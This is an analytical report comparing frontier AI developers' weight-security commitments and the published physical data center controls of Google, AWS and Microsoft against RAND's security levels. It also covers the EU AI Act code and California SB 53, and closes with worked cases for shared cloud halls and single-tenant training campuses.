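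Only the industry recommendation addresses the state attackers that concern a customer choosing a data center. A developer that wants its cloud provider to meet SL4 will therefore have to write the required controls into their contract.

### Other developers

Google DeepMind relies most directly on RAND's scale. Its September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security generally aligned with SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model can do. SL4 applies to a model that could fully automate the work of AI research teams. RAND's levels include a long list of physical controls, but because the framework recommends only general alignment, Google DeepMind can decide which of them it needs.

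In its February 2025 *Frontier Governance Framework*, Microsoft promises to protect high-risk models from most cybercrime groups and insider threats. For models that pose a critical risk, Microsoft expects to need physical limits on bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, similar to RAND's SL4 control. In its August 2025 *Risk Management Framework*, xAI stated that its security was sufficient to prevent theft by a motivated non-state actor, but did not extend that claim to states.

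OpenAI and Meta described the highest level of risk in more general terms. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company would halt development of a model with critical capabilities until it had specified adequate security controls. Meta's February 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* would restrict such a model to a small number of experts and protect it from theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta's promise is hard to enforce because the commercial condition might rule out expensive construction.

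Amazon's February 2025 *Frontier Model Safety Framework* builds on the security of AWS. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own many of the data centers they use, so the technicians there are often their own employees or contractors. A promise about insiders is therefore clearer when it comes from one of these companies than when it comes from a developer that rents its data centers.

All of these are 2025 editions. Companies revise such policies often, so anyone relying on one should check for a later version.

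### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty has applied since August 2025, but the article doesn't define "adequate".

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to resist, including insiders and non-state outsiders. To protect weights they haven't released, they must limit access to data centers and other sensitive workplaces to people who need it, and regularly inspect those sites for unauthorized people and devices.

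The inspections resemble the sweeps in RAND's SL3 benchmark, but the Code does not suggest intervals for them, as RAND does. The Code has no rule on the number of checkpoints, the strength of walls or who employs the guards. It also lets a signatory substitute other measures that achieve the same purpose. But unlike Anthropic's ASL standards, it refers explicitly to data centers, so a developer that rents its servers needs evidence that the provider carries out the inspections.

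Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the physical security rules. Meta declined to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft by insiders and outsiders, and to comply with what they publish. The law sets no standard for buildings, but it can make a voluntary promise legally binding. For example, a developer that publishes a monthly inspection schedule would have to keep to it. Publishing only a general commitment to physical security would leave a developer with much less to comply with. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a compliance document separate from its main policy.

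## What hyperscalers document about their data centers

A developer that rents its computers relies on the cloud provider for much of their physical protection. Google, AWS and Microsoft all describe that protection on public web pages, which are the first evidence a prospective customer can get. Google last updated its most detailed pages between May and July 2024, and warns that its practices may change. Most of the AWS and Microsoft pages are undated. The pages describe ordinary commercial facilities, not the separate regions that some providers run for classified government work.

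### Google's six layers

Google's undated page *Protecting the world’s data with industry-leading security* divides a data center into six layers. Layer 1 is the property boundary, marked by signs and a fence. Layer 2 adds an anti-climb fence, a vehicle crash barrier, thermal cameras with overlapping views, and guards who patrol at all hours. According to *The 6 Layers of Google GCP Data Center Security*, the trade website ServeTheHome's account of a Google video tour, the barrier is meant to stop a fully loaded truck.

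Layer 3 is the entrance to the building, with checkpoints, badge readers and iris scanners. In *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center*, Wong (2020) describes going through a "circle lock", a tubular doorway that admits one person at a time, checks their badge and scans their eyes. This makes it hard for an intruder to follow an employee in. The loading dock is also in Layer 3. Walls separate it from the rest of the building, trucks need approval to enter, and a guard must be present whenever staff send or receive a shipment.

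Layer 4 is the security operations center, where staff watch the cameras and sensors around the clock. Layer 5 is the data center floor. In an overview updated in July 2024, Google said the only way onto the floor was through a security corridor with both badge and biometric checks. Only approved employees in specific roles may enter. Google also uses metal detectors and cameras to stop anyone from taking equipment off the floor without permission.

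Layer 6 is the room where staff destroy old drives. The people who remove drives from servers pass them in through a two-way locker, so they never need to enter. Google erases the drives it can and shreds the rest. It requires two independent verifications before an erased drive leaves its custody.

Someone heading for a server would cross four of Google's six layers: the property line, the secure perimeter, the building entrance and the entrance to the floor. The other two, Layers 4 and 6, are a control room and a disposal room. A customer comparing a Google site with a rule about locked entryways should therefore count the doors on that route rather than the layers.

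### Within arm's length of a machine

Some of Google's threat scenarios assume that the attacker already has legitimate access to the data center floor. Google calls the area at risk the "physical-to-logical space". It extends from arm's length of a machine to the software environment running on it. On a page updated in May 2024, Google described three controls for this space:

- **Hardware hardening:** Google removes or disables exposed ports and locks the remaining ones through firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. It also encrypts stored data and monitors drives for signs of tampering.
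- **Anomalous event detection:** Software on each machine, some of it running on a small separate computer inside, reports events such as login attempts, newly inserted devices and tamper alarms.
- **System self-defense:** When several signals together suggest an attack, such as a rack door alarm and the opening of a machine's case, Google's systems can respond immediately. They can wipe sensitive data, cut the rack off from the network and move its work to other machines.

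These controls address the threat of a bribed technician. Google goes further and claims that an attacker who reaches a machine "can't extract any data". The mechanism it describes doesn't support a claim that strong, because the sensors have to detect the attack and the wipe has to finish before the attacker gets the data. An attacker who measures emissions doesn't need to open a door. A technician on an approved repair has a good reason to open both the rack and the machine, and Google doesn't explain how its systems would distinguish that repair from a theft.

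A fourth control might help. *Building core strength* (Farag and Plybon, 2023), which announced Google's paper on the subject, includes task-based access control. This control allows staff into a secure rack enclosure only if they have a valid business reason, and only for a limited time. The May 2024 page omits it, but Google's July 2024 overview includes it, so Google has probably kept it. It would at least stop a technician from opening a rack when no repair was due.

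A customer can't assume that its own racks have such enclosures, because Google installs them only "in certain scenarios" and doesn't specify which.

### AWS's gates, alarms and servers

AWS also organizes its security by layer. AWS's *Perimeter Layer* says that the features of the outermost layer depend on the location, and lists guards, fencing and intrusion detection among them. Security officers staff the entry gates, and supervisors watch both the officers and the visitors on camera. Watching the officers offers some protection against one who has taken a bribe.

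The next layer contains the building's power, cooling and fire equipment. AWS's *Infrastructure Layer* states that permission to enter one layer doesn't carry over to another. A chiller mechanic therefore shouldn't be able to enter a server room.

The server rooms are the innermost layer. AWS's *Data Layer* describes alarms that sound when someone forces a door or holds it open. It adds that servers can warn employees of attempts to remove data, and that AWS's systems automatically disable a server after a breach. This resembles Google's self-defense control, but AWS doesn't explain what the servers detect or what happens to data in their memory.

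According to AWS's *Data Center Controls*, people must also badge out of a server room, and an alarm sounds if they leave without doing so. The exit records let investigators work out who was in the room at a given time. The badge-out requirement also makes it harder to get in by following someone, because an intruder who never badged in can't badge out normally.

AWS gave more detail in 2015. *Think your data center is more secure than the cloud?* (Darrow, 2015) reported a talk by Jerry Hunter, then the company's vice president of infrastructure. Hunter described an outer fence that could stop a vehicle, either alone or with concrete barriers behind it. A second wall enclosed the chillers and electrical switchboards, and light beams between the two perimeters often served as tripwires. The doors to the data halls had metal detectors, and Hunter said disks had to be reduced to "confetti"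 before they could leave the site.

AWS's current descriptions of its perimeter, server rooms and data center controls don't mention metal detectors. AWS may still have them, since a short public description can leave out a lot. A customer who cares about them should get written confirmation rather than rely on a talk from eleven years ago. AWS's rule on disks is also looser now, allowing storage media to leave once staff have destroyed them or sanitized them by methods in NIST's guidelines. Sanitizing a drive properly can be as safe as shredding it, but it depends on staff carrying out and checking the procedure.

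### Microsoft's cameras and keys

Microsoft gives the fullest account of how staff control access. Steel and concrete fences surround the campus, and everyone enters through a defined access point with cameras and guards. Inside, cameras cover the front and back of every server rack. When a door alarm goes off, the control room automatically gets live video of the area.

Microsoft keeps camera recordings for at least 90 days, unless local law requires otherwise. That is long enough to investigate a missing server, but perhaps not a theft of weights, which the owner may not discover for months. A customer could ask Microsoft to keep footage of the customer's own racks for longer.

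Microsoft also uses locked server racks. An electronic cabinet holds the physical keys, and a security officer needs both a badge and a PIN to open it. Staff audit the keys every day and may not take them off site. If someone loses a key, Microsoft may change the locks on anything from a single rack to the entire facility.

Microsoft requires suppliers to record who handles each component in transit. Staff check every delivery against a ticket before scanning it into the inventory. When storage media leave the secure area, two data center employees must supervise the move, and authorized staff must stay with the media until they are destroyed. This is the clearest two-person rule for hardware that any of the three companies publishes. It covers drives leaving the secure area, when they are easiest to steal, but not repairs at the rack.

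The guards depend heavily on software. Microsoft says its security operators use applications to monitor access, review video and investigate alerts, and that the underlying systems are spread across hundreds of locations. A customer worried about state attackers should ask whether someone who broke into those systems at one site could open doors or disable cameras at another.

### A technician's path to the rack

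Suppose a provider's technician has to replace a failed part in a rack that holds model weights. The table shows the controls each company documents for the steps involved.

| Stage | Google | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Minimum access for the job; time-limited reason to open a secure rack enclosure | Business reason, named layer and end date; permissions by job function for regular staff | Approval by data center management, with an end date; "persistent access" for data center engineers |
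| Identity checks | Badge and iris scan at the building; badge and biometric before the floor | Two-factor check at least twice before the floor; biometrics at the perimeter and building entrances | Two-factor check with biometrics inside the building; another for highly sensitive areas |
| Search on the way in | Metal detectors, but no stated rule for entry | None in current descriptions | Full-body metal detection |
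| Check on personal devices | None stated | None stated | Approved devices only, with an unclear rule on visitors' phones |
| Second person at the rack | None stated | Escort for visitors only | Escort for visitors only |
| Search on the way out | Metal detectors | None in current descriptions; badge needed to exit | Full-body metal detection, then a final checkpoint |

All three companies limit access to people with a business reason, and AWS and Microsoft emphasize that permission expires. But these limits may not do much to stop a state that recruits one of the technicians who spend the most time near the servers, because the technician wouldn't need to invent a reason to visit. At AWS, employees who routinely need access get permissions based on their job, and a manager reviews those permissions regularly. Microsoft's description of Azure, its cloud business, lists data center engineers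 as having "persistent access to the environment", while the engineers who deploy or debug Azure's software mostly get temporary access.

All three companies have strong identity checks, including biometrics. *Nitro System security in context* states that AWS staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice before reaching the data center floor. These checks make a stolen badge hard to use, but they don't protect against misuse by the badge's rightful owner.

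Searches are a better defense against that person, and Microsoft documents them most clearly. In a March blog post, Microsoft (2018) described full-body metal detection on entry and exit. A metal detector may still miss a fingernail-sized memory card, which contains very little metal and can hold a 1-terabyte model. None of the companies publishes the sensitivity of its detectors.

Microsoft's rules on phones are hard to reconcile. Its main security description allows only approved devices onto the data center floor. Its asset management rules appear to let visitors carry personal laptops and phones into server rooms, but prohibit using them except for emergency calls and notes. Visitors may not take photos or plug a phone into equipment. If phones get in, enforcement depends on the escort noticing how visitors use them.

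AWS, Microsoft and Google document no rule that an employee repairing a server must have a colleague present, so a technician may be alone at the rack. AWS says that authorized staff continually escort visitors, and Microsoft requires visitors to stay with an escort who reviews what they do. Google doesn't describe an escort rule, but it limits the floor to approved employees. Microsoft's data center engineers escort cleaners and outside IT workers whom Microsoft calls "non-cleared". If an adversary recruited both an engineer and a contractor, the engineer could be the only person watching the contractor.

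The companies' published rules are stricter for software access than for physical access. On a page updated in June 2024, Google described a system in which engineers need a colleague's approval to access its most important services, even in most emergencies. AWS likewise requires several people to approve sensitive operations. According to the same Google page, technicians need only "a valid business reason" to physically access a machine.

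### Buildings that belong to someone else

Google designs and builds its own data centers but also puts some servers in other companies' buildings. In those buildings it adds its own biometric readers, cameras and metal detectors, which work independently of the building operator's. It also controls the network connections. Google says it aligns with the same regulatory standards at these sites, but it doesn't promise the same six layers of security. The operator may well provide the outer fence and its guards.

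Microsoft makes a narrower claim, describing extensive layers of protection at the data centers it physically manages. For other sites, the best public evidence is secondhand. The software company SymphonyAI reproduces text about Azure stating that the building operator's staff have no physical access to Azure's rooms and cages, and that Microsoft periodically reviews the facilities' security. If this is still the practice, the operator's staff can't reach the servers but may control the power, the cooling and the gate.

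AWS doesn't publish separate rules for leased buildings on its data center security pages. Its general statement that perimeter features depend on the location could cover anything from an isolated campus to a shared building in a city.

A customer therefore needs answers about a specific address.

### What the public pages leave out

Most of the missing details determine how well a site would resist a capable attacker. None of the three companies says how many guards a site has or whether they carry weapons. All three have staff monitoring alarms at all hours, but none publishes how long guards take to reach a data hall. Without that figure, a customer can't tell whether a site meets the 5- and 15-minute limits in the draft SL5 standard.

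Microsoft's guards conduct "periodic inspections" on foot, but the company doesn't say how often. None of the companies describes searching its data halls for hidden transmitters or keyloggers. They also don't mention shielding against electromagnetic emissions, which ordinary cloud customers have little reason to request.

Hyperscalers publish little about how they vet staff. Google and Microsoft say their guards undergo rigorous background checks but don't explain what the checks cover. They say even less about the technicians who handle the servers. At its GovCloud sites, AWS admits only employees whose US citizenship it has verified. The citizenship requirement narrows the pool of people a foreign state could place there, but it is little help in identifying employees who have debts or could be bribed.

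Independent audits fill some of these gaps. AWS says its auditors may watch camera footage, observe entrances and test electronic locks. Microsoft lists eight data center controls that auditors examine, including access reviews, surveillance and incident response. These audits can establish that a company follows its own procedures. But auditors assess controls against the requirements of each certification, and a company can pass without showing that it could withstand an attack by a state.

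Customers also have to check what an audit covers. AWS's *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2024), a public audit summary, covers AWS's data centers and many of its services for the year to September 2024. These services include Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from Amazon and other developers, but the report excludes the models themselves from the controls it describes. A developer that offers a model through Bedrock therefore can't use the report as evidence that AWS protects the model's weights.

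The companies give little explanation for what they withhold. AWS says its public account offers insight into "some of" its controls. It provides a nondisclosure agreement through Artifact, the portal where customers download compliance documents. AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026) directs customers to Artifact for two detailed audit reports covering April 2025 to March 2026. Microsoft also has a portal for audit reports.

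The obvious reason to keep guard numbers and response times secret is that they would help an attacker plan. That justifies keeping them off a public website, but it is a weaker reason to withhold them from a customer who has signed a confidentiality agreement and is about to store a frontier model in the building.

A provider that discloses little can also look less secure than it is. ServeTheHome described AWS as usually "more tight-lipped" than Google, but had heard from industry sources that the two companies' arrangements were similar. Differences between their published controls may therefore partly reflect how much each company discloses.

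### Encrypted drives and loaded weights

Hyperscale data centers need frequent repairs, and their technicians work near many customers' data. Operators can't stop every technician from stealing a drive, so they try to make the data on a stolen drive useless to the thief.

Google designed its infrastructure for many tenants from the start. It splits data into chunks, gives the chunks random names and copies them across many computers in different locations. It also encrypts the data before writing it to a drive. A thief who took one drive would have encrypted fragments of files belonging to unknown customers. Microsoft's technicians may handle storage devices, but they can't access the encryption keys.

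Microsoft also separates physical access to machines from software access to data. It prohibits anyone inside its data centers from logging in to the systems behind Microsoft 365. Azure's software teams have no physical access to the hardware by default. An attacker who needed both kinds of access would have to recruit at least two people.

This approach protects stored weights well. To steal a checkpoint from ordinary cloud storage, a thief would have to find the right drives among a huge number, remove them without setting off an alarm and obtain the keys from a separate system.

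Scattering data across distant machines protects a running model less well, because the GPUs that answer a request need every part of the model nearby. If an operator spread a 1-terabyte model evenly over the 72 GPUs in one Nvidia rack, each would hold about 14 gigabytes. A single rack can therefore contain a complete copy. On a campus that serves one developer, a thief wouldn't have to work out which racks held the model.

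Encryption also has gaps while a model is running, because processors have to decrypt the weights to use them. AWS says its systems support always-on encryption for memory, storage and network traffic, but it doesn't specify whether this includes the memory on AI accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that run the models. Google encrypts traffic between workloads, but exempts some high-performance workloads whose traffic stays within a data center's physical perimeter. It doesn't name them, but they probably include AI training, because the chips exchange so much data. Microsoft also encrypts network traffic "with some exceptions". If an exemption covers weights, the main protection against someone tapping a cable inside the building is its walls and staff.

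A thief would gain little by pulling a GPU out of a rack, because its memory is erased when it loses power. An attacker has to read the weights while the machine is running or steal a key that decrypts a stored copy. Either could take specialized equipment and time beside the rack, as the TEE.fail attack did. Google's rack enclosures and automatic wiping are the published controls best suited to stopping such attacks, but Google doesn't say whether it uses them on the machines that run AI models.

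## Comparing a facility with the requirements, control by control

A customer who has read the provider's documents can compare them with RAND's benchmarks and the draft SL5 standard, one control at a time. The customer needs to do some groundwork first, because the same building can be good enough for one copy of a model but not for another.

### What to settle before marking anything

The customer first chooses which attacker to defend against. SL3 is the benchmark for criminal gangs and ordinary insiders, SL4 for a state's standard operations, and SL5 for its top-priority ones. It is best to choose before reading what the provider offers, because afterward it's tempting to settle on whichever attacker the building already stops.

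The next step is to list every copy of the weights, including checkpoints, with an address for each. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that a checkpoint, which lets a long training run recover from a failure, is also a portable copy of the model. At SL2, RAND expects a developer either to block unapproved copies or to search its network for them regularly, so a developer at that level should have most of the list. The encryption keys need addresses too, because RAND's SL3 rule against shared machines covers the machines that hold keys as well as those that hold weights. Each address then gets its own set of marks.

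The customer also lists everyone who can reach the machines, by job and employer, and notes who approves their entry and whether their access expires. The list includes mechanics and suppliers as well as server technicians, since an attacker can use people who have no server password. RAND cites a Yahoo News report on the operation behind Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant at Natanz. The attackers reportedly set up several front companies to get a mechanic inside with a USB device, and also attacked five vendors.

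The customer can then give each control one of four marks:

- "Documented as met": a current document describes the control at the strength the chosen level requires.
- "Partly met": the provider describes the control, but in a weaker or narrower form, or without a number that the benchmark depends on.
- "Documented as not offered": the provider's own description rules the control out.
- "Not documented": the provider says nothing about it.

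### What a provider's silence means

"Not documented" is the hardest of these marks to interpret, because a provider may have device sweeps or armed guards without disclosing them. At SL4, RAND recommends that developers treat significant details of their weight security as sensitive, store the documents securely and discuss them only in secure places. A provider that followed this advice would publish less about its best-protected halls than about its ordinary ones.

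A customer deciding where to put a model can't rely on controls that nobody has confirmed, so the sensible rule is to count an undocumented control as unmet until the provider supplies evidence.

Published claims also need checking, because a provider's general page shows only that it uses a control somewhere, not that the control exists at the address on the customer's list.

A customer can address both problems by requiring evidence in the contract. AWS already gives customers certificates and reports under a nondisclosure agreement. For a frontier model, the contract should also name the facility's address, the required strength or frequency of each control, and the records the customer may inspect. For device sweeps, those records would be the dates, the rooms covered and the findings. The contract must also require the provider to maintain each control and give notice before changing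 it, because an audit report covers only the period the auditor examined.

### The table

The table compares RAND's levels with what AWS, Google and Microsoft publish about their standard shared service. The SL5 column combines RAND's benchmark with the draft standard. The last column credits a control if any one of the three companies documents it, so a customer's own provider may do worse than that column suggests. "Same" means that a level adds nothing to the previous level's requirement for that control.

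| Control | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 | Published practice | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path | Guards and digital systems; no individual or pair enters without further approval | Interlocking doors at every entrance | Identity checks at the building and again before the floor | Documented as met at SL3; partly met above |
| Intruder sweeps | For example, hourly | Same | Same | Patrols at all hours, with no stated interval | Partly met |
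| Device sweeps | For example, monthly | Same | Same | Nothing published | Not documented |
| Shared machines | None shared with other organizations | Same | Same | Shared by default; dedicated servers available | Documented as not offered by default |
| Separate room | No rule | At least a separate room | Red Zone | Customers' data spread over shared machines | Documented as not offered in standard service |
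| Device ban | Only in isolated rooms | No digital devices in or near the setup | Same, and no wireless equipment | Visitors may carry phones at Microsoft; no rule from the others | Documented as not offered at Microsoft; otherwise not documented |
| Two-person integrity | No rule | Covers entry only | Nobody alone with the system | Two staff supervise drives that leave Microsoft's secure area | Partly met |
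| Armed guards | No rule | No rule | Several, at all times | Guards at all hours, with no mention of weapons | Not documented |
| Equipment inspection | No rule | No rule | Every device on the isolated network, for example weekly | Checks on delivery at Microsoft; tamper sensors at Google | Partly met |
| Emissions shielding | No rule | Away from untrusted devices, windows and thin shared walls | Shielded rooms and racks | Nothing published | Not documented |
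| Alarm response | No time limit | No time limit | 5 or 15 minutes | Staff monitor alarms at all hours; no times published | Partly met |

Only the barriers row is marked "documented as met", and only at SL3. The mark covers the number of checkpoints but does not establish whether a provider's own guards satisfy RAND's rule about who handles security.

Several of the marks depend on how strictly the customer interprets the benchmark. At SL4, nobody may reach the weights alone or in pairs "without further approval or validation". AWS approves each access request individually and sets a date when access ends. That looks like further approval, but standing permissions for technicians who work there every day do not. Counting each iris scan as validation, as a provider might, would defeat the purpose of the rule, because the scanner would still admit a technician whom an attacker had recruited.

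The providers may deserve a better rating than "partly met" for intruder sweeps. Microsoft films the front and back of every rack, and someone watching those cameras could spot a hidden intruder sooner than an hourly patrol would. RAND gives its patrol intervals only as examples, so a security team could reasonably accept good camera coverage in place of some patrols.

Technology is a weaker substitute for device sweeps. Google's machines report when someone plugs in a device, which would catch many keyloggers. They wouldn't necessarily detect a battery-powered transmitter taped under the floor, because it never connects to a machine. Technology has a similar limit as a substitute for inspecting the equipment itself. Google uses attestation, where the hardware supports it, to keep unauthorized devices out of service, but attestation can't be expected to detect a drilled hole or a replaced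 power cable.

To assess alarm response, a customer should ask the provider how long a guard takes to reach the hall after an alarm, rather than how long someone takes to acknowledge it. AWS sends door alarms immediately to its security operations centers, which work around the clock, analyze each alarm and support the local teams. This analysis uses part of the 5 or 15 minutes allowed for a response, before a guard has started moving.

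### Why certificates leave some rows empty

Providers often answer questions about security with a certificate. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation published a gap analysis that helps explain how much a certificate can establish. It surveyed widely used security standards, including several from NIST, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and the Cloud Security Alliance's control matrices. It looked for places where their assumptions about a system's architecture, and about where operators can monitor traffic and enforce rules, do not hold for AI training. Its test case was a single-owner, single-tenant data center used to train frontier models.

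The foundation found six groups of gaps. Ordinary defenses concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a data center, but a training cluster's heaviest traffic runs between its own machines, in volumes that make inspection difficult. An attacker who controls the systems that manage the machines may be able to spread across the whole cluster. Few companies make the specialized hardware, so buyers have little leverage over its security. Existing standards don't adequately cover checkpoints. Monitoring that works in an office network may be infeasible at the speed of a training cluster. Operators who stop a run to investigate lose expensive computing time.

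The sixth gap is in the building's shielding. Outside classified environments, data center standards "rarely recommend sufficient emanations controls", although these controls matter more against capable states. A facility can therefore pass an audit with no faults and still have no evidence to enter in the shielding row. A certificate is more useful for barriers, visitor records and alarm monitoring, which ordinary standards cover.

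The Foundation for American Innovation considers many of the controls in existing standards essential. It recommends starting from NIST's high-impact set and adding rules for AI, much as the draft SL5 standard does. It warns that until someone finishes that work, developers and operators must either treat an AI facility like a traditional data center or improvise their own controls. Two providers could then both claim "AI-grade" security and mean different things, so a customer should ask for the list of controls behind the claim.

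### First case: serving from a shared hall

Suppose a developer serves a 1-terabyte model to the public from an ordinary commercial cloud region. Other customers' workloads run in the same data hall. The GPU servers load the weights from the provider's standard storage, and the provider's key management service holds the encryption keys.

At SL3, the arrangement fails if any of the relevant machines are shared with other organizations. This is easiest to fix for the GPU servers, because the developer can rent whole servers so that nobody else's software runs on them. Doing so removes the risk, described in NIST's July 2026 draft, that an attacker breaks out of one customer's virtual machine and reaches the underlying server or another customer's memory.

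Storage is easier to overlook. Google normally spreads its customers' data across tens of thousands of similar, shared machines. The exception is sole-tenant nodes, which are servers reserved for one customer's virtual machines. A developer could reserve every GPU server it uses and still fail SL3 because its checkpoints are in shared storage.

Key storage raises the same difficulty. Google runs some of its key management services on machines dedicated to the service, which may hold keys for many customers. RAND's rule, taken literally, requires key storage that no other organization uses. A provider could reasonably argue that specialized key hardware separates customers much better than an ordinary server does. The customer should record the shared storage as an exception and give that reason, instead of marking the control as met.

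A developer may also let the hyperscaler sell access to the model through the hyperscaler's own API, in which case the hyperscaler runs the service as well as the building. At SL3, RAND allows no third-party service to access the weights. This rule can't exclude every provider, because RAND plainly permits cloud hosting at that level, but it seems meant to exclude a service that another company operates and sells.

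If the developer fixes all of this with dedicated servers, storage and keys, the mark for shared machines improves to "documented as met". The verdict at SL3 then depends on the rows that the provider hasn't documented, mainly device sweeps. The weights would be considerably harder for a gang or a dishonest employee to steal.

At SL4, the hall still fails because it has no separate room, whatever the evidence on the other rows shows. Other customers never enter a hyperscaler's hall, but the room still matters because it limits how many of the provider's staff have a reason to be near the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each technician had a 1 percent chance of accepting a bribe, independently of the others. If 40 technicians could reach the racks, the chance that at least one would accept is about 33 percent (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). If the developer's room admitted only four of them, the chance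 would be about 4 percent. A state would choose its targets more carefully than this calculation assumes, but the room would still reduce the number of people it could target.

A separate room wouldn't be enough for this developer to meet SL4 either, because RAND's limit on outgoing data is hard to reconcile with running a busy public service. RAND's newer design for highly secure inference data centers covers serving models, but only for restricted uses.

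### Second case: training on a single-tenant campus

Now suppose the developer trains its next model on a campus where it is the only customer. A cloud company owns the site, employs the guards and technicians, and is still building two of the halls. The model's checkpoints and keys stay on the campus.

Single tenancy fully meets two requirements. No other organization uses the machines, as SL3 requires, and the weights have an entire building, which is more than the separate room SL4 requires. The developer can draw the boundary of its protected setup around the halls and restrict what crosses it.

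Some other controls become easier to introduce. The provider can ban phones without inconveniencing other customers' visitors and require two people at every repair without slowing anyone else's work. Other organizations' equipment is farther away, which helps protect against the simpler emissions attacks. But none of these controls comes with the lease, so a technician can still work alone at a rack if the provider runs the campus by its standard rules.

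| Control | Shared hall | Single-tenant campus |
|---|---|---|
| Shared machines | Fails at SL3 unless servers, storage and keys are dedicated | Closed |
| Separate room | Fails at SL4 | Closed |
| Device ban | Hard to impose on a hall that others use | Possible, if the contract requires it |
| Two-person integrity | Would affect repairs for other customers | Possible, if the contract requires it |
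| Intruder and device sweeps | Evidence needed | Evidence needed |
| Armed guards | Evidence needed | Evidence needed |
| Equipment inspection | Evidence needed | Evidence needed, for far more machines |
| Emissions shielding | Evidence needed | More distance from neighbors; shielding still needs evidence |
| Alarm response | Evidence needed | Evidence needed, over a larger site |

The campus also has problems that the shared hall doesn't, since every rack is a target and construction crews work close to running machines. Another company's employees still maintain the servers, so SL4's rule on third parties could be an obstacle here too.

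On this evidence, the campus could pass SL3 if the provider documented its sweeps and the customer accepted the provider's guards. SL4 would require changes to how people work there, particularly who may enter and what they may carry, and SL5 would require changes to the building.

### How much frontier training is on single-tenant campuses

The failures in the first case would apply to the most valuable weights if developers trained their best models in ordinary cloud regions. If they train on their own campuses instead, shared machines are much less of a concern, and the remaining rows matter more.

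Epoch AI publishes the best current evidence, a list of large AI data centers with their owners and users. It measures each site in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The record for the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. These were the six largest on its estimates for mid-June 2026:

| Campus | H100-equivalents | Owner | Users |
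|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | 760,000 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 740,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| New Carlisle | 690,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2 | 560,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | 510,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 450,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

Three of the six campuses serve a single company and hold just over half of the group's computing power. The other three have two or three users each, far fewer than the thousands of customers in a commercial region. A campus with several users can still satisfy SL4's rule on space if each user has its own room or building, but Epoch AI's list doesn't show how the users divide the halls.

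Only Prometheus is owned and used by the same company, Meta. The Foundation for American Innovation's test case, with one tenant and one owner, therefore fits Meta better than Anthropic or OpenAI, which own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

The share of computing capacity at single-user sites also differs between developers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the use of about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and OpenAI about 1.74 million. Sites that Epoch AI lists with one developer as the only user account for roughly 680,000 of Anthropic's total, or 57 percent, and 400,000 of OpenAI's, or 23 percent. Anthropic's figure excludes Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI site that the list now assigns to Anthropic, because Anthropic agreed to rent it only in 2026. Given the uncertainty in the totals, Anthropic's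 share could be anywhere from 40 to 81 percent and OpenAI's from 18 to 32 percent. Both shares also depend on each counted site having had the same users in December 2025 as in June 2026.

None of these figures covers training alone. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing for research and training and the other half for serving users. In 2024, most of its research and training computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. No public source gives the share of frontier training done on single-tenant campuses, so it has to be inferred. The largest runs benefit from having a lot of computing in one place, and the sites with the most computing have one to three users. The criticism of multi-tenant halls therefore probably applies to little of the largest-scale training.

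It applies much more to serving. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) excludes from its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic the machines on which hyperscalers run those developers' models for their own cloud customers. Including them might raise each developer's total by around 25 percent. OpenAI receives part of the revenue from this service but has no operational control over the machines. So a developer that guards its training campus well may have complete copies of the same model in buildings where another company decides who enters.

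When Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* appeared, the 13 large US sites it covered held only about 15 percent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. Most of the rest is unrelated to frontier models, but some of it is used for them. Anthropic, for example, rents many chips from Amazon and Google outside its Indiana campus.

Tenancy can also change quickly. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, built Colossus 1 for its own models. Epoch AI reports that by May 2026 the company had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 is now a single-tenant facility whose owner competes with its tenant. A tenant in this position should treat the owner's staff as potential agents of a rival as well as of a state, and should repeat the whole comparison whenever a lease changes.

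### The case for hyperscaler practice

Hyperscalers could reasonably answer much of this criticism by arguing that the table counts guards and doors but gives too little weight to what happens when someone gets past them. They have also run large data centers for many years, while a developer opening its first campus would have to learn how to screen technicians, track drives and respond to alarms. RAND partly agrees. It thinks small and medium-sized organizations are probably better off relying on large, trusted security platforms, and that very well-resourced organizations with greater needs should add their own measures.

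Hyperscale providers can afford to develop hardware that few of their customers could. Google designs its own server boards and network equipment, vets its component suppliers, and puts its Titan security chip in servers and peripherals to identify legitimate devices. A machine that isn't running the intended software can't get the credentials it needs to join the production network. If a technician swapped in a tampered component that an inspection for drill holes could easily miss, these checks might catch it before it touched any customer's data.

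Locked ports, encrypted drives and automatic wiping limit what a person at the rack can do. Hyperscalers can fairly argue that a stolen drive is useless to the thief, and that money for armed guards might do more good if spent on better chips.

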